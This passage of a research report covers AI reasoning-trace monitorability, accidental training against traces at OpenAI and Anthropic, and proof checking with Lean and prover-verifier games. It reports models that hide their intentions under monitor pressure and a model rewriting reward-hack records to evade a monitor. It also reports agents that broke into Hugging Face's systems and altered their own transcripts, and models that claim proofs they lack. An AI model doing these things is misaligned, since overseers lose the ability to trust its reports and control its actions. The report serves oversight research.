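The comparison of judges is also too coarse to exclude a weak influence. If two judges without the trace disagree in 3% of cases because of small differences in their instructions, the test could easily miss a judge whose score depends on the trace in 1% of cases. Redwood guesses that the whole RL run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The judge would then have scored attempts containing 150 billion of them, and 1% of that is 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks even that could plausibly exceed the amount of RL in almost all published research on how fast training damages monitorability. The true scale of the RL is unknown because OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls that scale the most important fact missing from the disclosure.

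Overall, Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the error would otherwise have added about deploying the affected models. If news of the error alone had raised Redwood's estimate of some risk by one percentage point, the evidence would have lowered it by 0.8 points. The 80% figure is a judgement about risk, not the probability that the traces are undamaged.

Redwood separately estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the models learned to keep power-seeking goals or similar warning signs out of their reasoning traces. Even then, it thinks the traces would probably reveal a harmful action as the model took it, but they would no longer provide earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on that model's outputs might also inherit the problem.

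How convincing OpenAI's case is depends a good deal on how much the reader trusts the company. Redwood says the case looks very reasonable if the reader assumes the undisclosed evidence supports it, but "absolutely not convincing" if the reader suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on traces. Four months later, its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given the program that computes rewards access to the trace in about 8% of RL episodes. Anthropic said the error was confined to office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, as in RLHF. The same error had affected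 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. In one test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it apparently wasn't storing information in its exact choice of words. But a paraphrase can't restore anything the model left out of its visible reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about whether it left anything out.

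Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. For Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples to grading, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. The post, published before OpenAI's disclosure, contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which had "seemingly" kept its own traces free of such pressure.

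Webull, a share-trading platform that carries company news, reports that Anthropic later estimated that reasoning was exposed to grading in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reports that new controls are meant to bring that share below 0.1%.

Redwood doesn't regard these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on traces in its assessment of risk. A different finding in the Mythos report may be more worrying for anyone who uses the traces to judge answers. Anthropic tested its training monitors on known kinds of reward hacking, and they caught about 90%. One kind they didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the judge accepted it.

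### How the errors compare with laboratory experiments

In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a penalty from a monitor made reasoning traces look honest while the models kept cheating. The companies found nothing as severe, but their models were under a different kind of pressure, and the companies had fewer ways to measure its effect.

| | Attempts in which the judge saw the trace | Comparison without that exposure | Effect |
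|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues' penalty | All | Same kind of model, task reward only | Monitor missed more cheating |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | A small share | Training rerun | No change in monitorability score |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | None | Score fairly constant |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | None reported | Unknown |

The pressure depends on the share of attempts affected, how much the trace changes the score, and how long the training lasts. Anwar and colleagues' monitor judged the trace itself, so an incriminating sentence could directly lower the reward. OpenAI's judges gave much the same scores whether or not they saw the trace, which suggests far weaker pressure per attempt. Anthropic hasn't published a similar comparison, so its 8% could represent more pressure than OpenAI's share of at most 1.5%.

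In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a small amount of training against a monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with too much, the agents hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Anwar and colleagues' coding models showed a similar pattern. A good test result after a little of this training is therefore encouraging, but a developer can't tell from it how much more would lead the model to hide its intentions.

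An experiment in Anthropic's report roughly illustrates the difference between light and heavy pressure. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that a monitor would be less likely to detect it. After one attempt at each, the monitor still detected every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The model was trying to evade the monitor on request, so this is a much harsher test than accidental grading.

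The results for GPT-5.4 Thinking and Mythos Preview are hard to interpret without comparison models. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability often rises early in RL. If ordinary training was raising GPT-5.4 Thinking's score while the judge was lowering it, the score could have stayed constant even though the error did harm. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the best evidence against this, but its result may not carry over to a model that reasons at greater length.

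None of these investigations measured the evidence ratio. A judge that sees the trace might reward tidy or confident reasoning, which could make wrong answers more convincing without hiding any misbehaviour. OpenAI came closest to testing this with its experiments on how confident traces sound. It found no change, but it didn't compare the reasoning behind right and wrong answers.

Redwood suspects that two other sources of pressure on traces, spillover from graded answers and training on the outputs of earlier models, could each matter more than accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because they don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, so training on one affects the other. Redwood therefore warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on keeping traces ungraded.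 GPT-6 Astra supports this warning, because its control over its traces rose sharply even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it faced no significant direct pressure.

### Detecting the errors

Even if accidental grading does little harm, a developer needs to know that it happened. Redwood Research suggests that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the judge or reward program received, though this check could miss the error if it is rare.

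| Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's reported target) | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

People could have found the largest error in an afternoon, but finding smaller ones requires automation. Redwood proposes altering the trace while leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, then checking whether the score changes. A program can do this for very many attempts. This test could still miss a judge that responds only to rare content, such as a stated wish for power, because few random alterations would add or remove such content. Searching the judge's input for text from the trace avoids that problem, but it can't show whether the text affected the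 score.

Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of person-weeks. It admits that its account of what went wrong inside the company is speculation, and people who don't have to maintain the training system may well underestimate the work involved.

### Disclosure and outside checks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers publish monitorability results and, "all else equal", avoid training traces to "look nice". It does not recommend publishing the traces themselves, because public attention could push companies to clean them up. Korbak and colleagues took no position on publication for much the same reason.

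These recommendations would not have exposed OpenAI's error, since the monitorability score barely moved. Outsiders would have needed to know that a judge saw the traces, how often it did, and whether anyone had trained a comparison model. The brief is also easy to satisfy, because it allows other considerations to override its advice and specifically mentions that grading the reasoning may turn out to be worth the loss of monitorability. That flexibility is reasonable while the evidence is so incomplete, but it lets a company grade traces on purpose and still claim to follow the brief.

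Outside review has already improved one of OpenAI's disclosures. Redwood initially struggled to assess the main claims, and OpenAI responded by adding answers to Redwood's most important questions. Anthropic had gone further with an earlier risk report by giving METR unpublished evidence. METR endorsed the overall assessment of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. OpenAI could also use confidential access to share the scale of its RL, which reviewers need to know but competitors could find useful.

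Outsiders can run some of the tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI released most of the datasets in its test suite and the code for computing the score. The release is most useful for open models, whose full traces anyone can read.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal argument for going beyond voluntary disclosure. It holds that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for greater capability. It opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) explains how much the investigation depended on what the agents had written. Investigators from METR and Redwood worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't question the main model involved.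 They would have had much less evidence if training had already taught that model to keep its plans out of its traces.

A trace can be unreliable even if it isn't graded. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, and METR found successful, small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry would prefer tools that read a model's internal computation, but acknowledges that these are still immature.

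Investigators of accidental grading also need companies to keep records, especially of what each judge received during training. OpenAI could look for past errors only because it still had enough information about its earlier runs. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve.

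Delaney, Guest and Araujo's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers voluntary agreements, national rules and international ones, along with ways to verify that companies comply. The choice depends on the monitorability tax, because a company that bears a large one alone may lose business to competitors. Korbak and colleagues add that a firm commitment to protect traces in their present form could rule out better safety methods. Both objections are stronger against a ban on grading traces than against a duty to detect and report such grading, because a reporting duty would still let developers use a training signal that might prove valuable.

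## Mathematical proofs read by experts or checked by software

The companies that accidentally graded traces looked for hidden misbehaviour and didn't check whether the reasoning was valid, which is what mathematicians check when they read a proof. Proofs are the main output of most research mathematics, so grading a model's proofs is the most direct test of whether the explanation it presents establishes what it claims.

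### Olympiad proofs in 2025

By early 2025, leading models matched top human competitors on contests such as the AIME, where only the final answer counts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of 7.

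The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 stated that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

The researchers also tried using models as graders. They gave each grader the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded solution.

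| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' score | o4-mini's score | o3-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its highest score to QwQ, whose proofs were nearly worthless. The newer o4-mini's scores were much closer to the experts' for most models, but it rated o1-pro's proofs slightly above R1's, even though the experts had given R1 ten times as many points. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards OpenAI's models. Presentation may also have contributed, because the experts found the solutions from o1-pro and o3-mini unusually clear and well organised.

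Some of the failures seem to come from training on final answers. One problem asked for all positive whole numbers k that make a certain expression a whole number for every n. QwQ worked out that every even k does, but then gave a boxed 2 as its final answer, apparently because its training had rewarded boxed numbers. Models also checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. That often earns full marks when only the answer is graded, but it isn't a proof. On the hardest problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the experts couldn't find.

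Arcuschin and colleagues, who had shown models arguing for both sides of a comparison, found a related fault in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Models sometimes reached the right answer by an unjustified leap and presented the leap as rigorous. The researchers called these leaps illogical shortcuts.

### A grader for proofs

These results are now history. In November 2025, DeepSeek described a model trained to write proofs that a grader would accept, and the grader was itself a trained model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain the method, which has four parts:

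1. **The grader.** Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs of olympiad problems. A proof earned 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal error or gap. The grader learned by RL to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
2. **The check on the grader.** A grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the fault reports, as the second grader rated them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before.
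3. **The prover.** The proof-writing model had to add an assessment of its own proof. The grader's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment made up the other 24%.
4. **Retraining.** As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof, used the second grader to confirm any faults it reported, and trained the grader on the resulting labels.

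The prover's reward makes it costly to bluff. If the second grader gives full marks to every accurate assessment, the rewards are:

| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Correct | 0 |

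For the hardest contests, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and used the faults it found to write better ones, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the best proof for each problem. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, where it scored 118 out of 120 and the best human score was 90.

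The grader's approval also remained informative. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the other four the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. Four failures are too few to calculate a reliable evidence ratio, but the result differs sharply from that of models that claimed success on almost everything.

#### What protects the grader

During training, models have learned to fool many judges, including one that gave full marks to a single empty sentence. DeepSeek's grader should be harder to exploit this way because it marks proofs down for missing steps as well as false ones. The prover could also solve many of its training problems, so it could raise its score by writing correct proofs.

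The second grader examines only the faults that the first grader reports, so it catches false alarms but not oversights. Repetition and retraining protect against oversights. If the first grader detects a certain flaw 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

However, the search could produce about 8,000 refined proofs of one problem. If all of them had flaws of that kind, we would expect around ten to pass. If the grader instead detected the flaw 20% of the time, the chance that even one would pass is about 0.5%. The protection therefore depends heavily on how well the grader detects the subtlest flaws, and repeating the check doesn't help with a flaw it never detects. Retraining could make the grader miss such a flaw permanently, because the automatic procedure labels a proof correct when no check finds a genuine fault. Shao and colleagues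 report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, and they used no human labels in the last two rounds of training.

### The 722 manuscripts

Research problems are a harder test because they have no marking scheme and few people can read the proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems that leading mathematicians had set in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, the company first thought it had solved six, then withdrew one claim.

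In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems with proofs in Lean, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and this time disclosed the number of failures. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, and solved or made progress on 372. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

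The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and fixing an outdated citation.

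#### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

The error rate of 0.4% (3 of 722 manuscripts) includes only errors that someone had found and OpenAI had acknowledged after one day, and a specialist may need weeks to check a single difficult proof. That rate would be excellent for any collection of research papers, but estimating the true rate requires knowing how many of the manuscripts people had read by then, which nobody has reported.

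About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, leaving roughly 400 without it. If experts had thoroughly checked all 400 and found only these three bad ones, the error rate for that group would be under 1%. If they had found the three by checking 40 chosen at random, the estimated error rate would be 7.5%, or about 30 bad manuscripts in the group.

How to count the mistakes is also unclear. The three withdrawals had one cause, so they count as one independent mistake, but some of the 14 revisions fixed proofs that were wrong when first published. None of the three withdrawals had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code prevents errors, because a single mistake would fall in the group without code 55% of the time by chance.

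To judge how far to trust the model's proofs, readers need the unpublished attempts as much as the published ones, because they would show how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false. On more than 3,600 problems, it produced nothing that OpenAI released. A finished proof is strong evidence if the model recognised most of those failures itself. But if OpenAI had to discard many convincing but false proofs, the model would be much less reliable for someone without OpenAI's means of checking. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which are too few to show who caught most of the failures.

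OpenAI warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Readers had good reason to treat these results differently from those with formal proofs.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof is one that a computer has checked down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. Authors can use Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

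Translating a written proof into Lean used to be extremely slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody can read a proof that long, but the kernel checks it, so nobody has to read it to establish that the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to understand why it is true still needs a readable argument.

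The kernel compares the proof with a statement in Lean, not with the sentence in the paper. Suppose a paper makes this false claim: there is a whole number larger than every prime. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that the primes never end, so no such number exists. A careless translator might nevertheless write:

```
theorem larger_than_every_prime :
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → ∃ N : ℕ, p < N :=
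  fun p _ => ⟨p + 1, Nat.lt_add_one p⟩
```

The second line is the statement. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", so the line means that for every prime p there is a whole number N larger than p. This is true because N can be different for each prime. The third line proves it by setting N to p + 1 and using the fact that p is less than p + 1. Lean correctly accepts the proof.

The paper's claim needs the two phrases in the other order: ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p < N. This says that a single N exceeds every prime, and Lean would not accept any proof of it. The proof Lean did accept contains no error, but someone who saw only the English sentence, the theorem's name and a report that Lean had accepted the proof would be misled about a basic fact of arithmetic.

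Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of the opposite mistake. A natural translation of Fermat's Last Theorem omits the condition that the numbers must be positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false. People usually notice this kind of mistake because nobody can prove the statement. A translation that makes the claim easier to prove, as in the example about primes, is more dangerous because everything appears to work.

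### Checking the statement

In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or one in eight, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all, according to a Xena Project post. A paper that comes with Lean code therefore hasn't necessarily had its main theorem proved in Lean. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the post gives no reason to think that the main theorems are wrong.

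An expert can usually compare a short Lean statement with the English in minutes, but some statements depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Stating one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means. One blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and wrote that the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This argument is reasonable because a mistake in defining one of the groups on the list would probably make the classification false and unprovable, but it wouldn't work for a mistake that made the theorem trivial.

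In *The Footprint Moved*, the small website Artificial Wasteland applied the blog's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six different kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is only one site's audit of itself, but the errors were where the example about primes suggests they would be.

#### The written proof may still be wrong

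Even if the statement is right, Lean checks only the Lean proof, not the written one. When an AI system translates a paper's argument into Lean and one step doesn't work, it may find another way to reach the same conclusion. Lean then verifies the theorem, but the paper still contains the bad step.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem if its formal statement is right, but it means that the Lean check doesn't cover the written proof, so a person still needs to check it.

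They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still check a particular translation.

### Why training can't wear the evidence away

A judge's approval becomes weaker evidence during training because the model learns what the judge overlooks, but writing style doesn't affect whether a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof. If the statement is fixed and false, and the kernel has no bugs, no proof of it will pass, however many times the model tries. A proof that passes is therefore equally good evidence whether the model was trained on answers, trained against a judge, or trying to deceive its reader.

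This protection depends on who writes the statement. In Anwar and colleagues' formal-translation experiments, the models could cheat because they wrote the Lean statements themselves. A developer can prevent this by having a person write the statement first and asking the model only for the proof. The proof also must not add axioms or use "sorry", a Lean keyword that marks a missing step.

The other weak point is a bug in the kernel. In July 2026, for example, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the "disproof" because it exploited a bug that allowed a proof of anything. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too.

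In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), replied in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that the nanoda bug had already been fixed. Both are right, but the episode shows that two checkers are less independent in practice when a capable model can search both for weaknesses.

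Developers can repair a kernel much more completely than a judge. They fixed Lean's bug within an hour of the report, and anyone can rerun old proofs through the corrected version. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent with standard set theory, and it can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The software used to build con-leche could still have bugs, so another checker runs a version of con-leche translated into a different programming language.

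When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That could change if developers heavily reward models for proofs that pass, which is a good reason to use several checkers from the start.

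### Questions without a checker

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but outside mathematics, disagreements are usually about the premises. In the earlier physics question about a violin mute, a formal proof could establish that adding mass to a vibrating system lowers its frequency, but not that a mute acts mainly by adding mass, because that is a fact about violins. A medical recommendation similarly depends on facts about trials and patients, and a legal argument often depends on words such as "reasonable" that have no agreed formal definition.

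Software is the main exception because a program is already a formal object. People can write a specification of what a program should do and prove that the program meets it, as Breitner and colleagues did for con-leche. But the specification can be wrong, just as a theorem's translation can. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

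Many everyday questions contain parts that a program can check, such as a calculation or a quotation, and checking them rules out some errors. A person or another model has to judge the rest, and a convincing mistake can fool either one. Prover-verifier games are one attempt to make that judgement easier by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

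## Trials of training for reasoning that others can check

In a prover-verifier game, the weaker model that checks the solutions is also trained, and it learns from the stronger model's attempts to deceive it. Anil and others introduced the idea in 2021 and tested it on simple tasks with yes-or-no answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models that solve school mathematics problems.

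### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, that scores how likely each solution is to be right. An instruction gives the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Each round has two stages:

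1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts afresh and trains by RL against the new verifier. The round ends when its sneaky solutions score as high as its helpful ones.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. For a solution that scores 0.8 above the average, or one that scores below it, the rewards are:

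| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky role, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Either role, below average | −1 | −1 |

An unconvincing solution loses a point whatever its answer, so this reward puts convincing the verifier first. The researchers also tried a reward that put the role first, which worked less well. They suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

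The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers solely to deceive it. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded after the initial round, even with 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4. An even smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

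#### What happened to human readers

The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a comparison, they trained a model only on whether its answers were right. That model began solving each problem in several ways within one response, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People became slower and less accurate at judging its work, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

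The game had the opposite effect. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is encouraging because no human judgements went into the training.

The game substantially reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the resulting model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers.

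The game also makes the sneaky role better at deceiving people. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but a later one might have a single flaw, such as an equation that doesn't match the sentence it came from. People's accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds, though the researchers warn that this pilot test had design flaws. Unlike the verifier, the human readers weren't trained on each round's deceptions. And because one model plays both roles, the developer is left with a model that has practised writing convincing wrong solutions and may do so again if simply told to.

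Another weakness is that the verifier's labels depend only on the final answer, so training does not teach it to reject solutions whose errors cancel out.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could keep its reasoning separate from the proof it presents. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only on right answers, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. The verifier receives only the translation, so this method would suit a developer that wants to leave reasoning traces ungraded.

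The accuracy cost almost disappeared on school mathematics problems:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The last figure may exaggerate the advantage, because in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game the model had to write its checkable proof without reasoning first. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss. They didn't test the translations on people either, and report only that the text generally became shorter and more structured.

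A more basic problem arises when the solver is wrong, which happened 43% of the time. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator then tries to convince the verifier of the wrong answer, as a sneaky prover does. The reward in the experiment is less extreme. When the solver is wrong, a translation loses points for being more convincing than average but loses even more for being less convincing, so the translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average.

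Readers are protected only if the verifier can't be fooled, and Kim and Lee's theorem describes an equilibrium in which it can't be. Until the verifier reaches that point, the translator could lower the evidence ratio by writing tidy explanations for wrong answers. The translator would be more useful if it could report that it had found no checkable argument for the solver's answer.

### Good examples and direct rewards

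Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for the nearly empty traces that outcome rewards had produced on some of their puzzles. In one, they trained the model on a few good traces before RL. They chose eight puzzles on which causal importance (how much the answer depends on the trace) and sufficiency (whether another model can get the answer from the trace) had both ended close to zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, trained the small model to imitate the traces but not the final answers, and then ran ordinary RL on outcomes.

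| Example traces | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Perhaps the model hadn't used its trace because it hadn't learned a useful way to write these problems out. Once the examples provided one, RL could reward the model for using it.

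A model trained by imitation can copy the look of good reasoning without its substance. The choice of teacher matters because reasoning can be easy to read and still be bad, as with o3-mini's olympiad proofs, which were unusually clear but almost worthless. A developer would need to check the training examples, which is feasible when there are only 64.

For the other remedy, which needs no expert, Yu and colleagues added the causal-importance or sufficiency score directly to the outcome reward. Adding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RL. The extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model almost always failed.

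A model can easily cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into the trace, so that the second model no longer needs to see the question separately. To test for this, the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question from the traces and scored them again. The scores still rose during training, so copying doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Mistaken reasoning is harder to exclude. With the weights that worked best, a right answer and a sufficient trace earn one point each, so a wrong answer with a complete but mistaken derivation earns as much as a right answer with no usable working. Training could make the reasoning behind wrong answers more complete too, so the evidence ratio might rise or fall. A model could also exploit a causal-importance reward by staying undecided until its last line, even if the earlier lines did little to settle the answer. Yu and colleagues found more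 useful intermediate steps in the traces, which suggests that this wasn't the main effect.

### Traces that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a method in which other models have to finish a model's reasoning. A "speaker" model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its lines, and three "listener" models continue from each cut. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

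This reward conflicts with correctness. Training on agreement alone made the speaker less accurate. The researchers tried adding three points for a right answer, but that was not enough, probably because a wrong answer could still score higher. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach earns 9 points, while a right answer that only five reach earns 5 + 3 = 8, so RL favours the wrong answer.

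The conflict is likely to be worst on hard problems. The right answer may depend on an idea that comes late in the trace, or on the speaker noticing an earlier mistake, and a listener that starts before that point may miss the idea or the correction. The models agree most easily on an answer they would all tend to give anyway, including a misconception they share.

Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore separated the two aims. They first trained the speaker by RL for agreement, then taught it right answers by imitation, without directly training the text of the trace. The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over four sets of reasoning problems. The last column shows how often the model acknowledged a user's hint when the hint had changed its answer.

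| Training | Right answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
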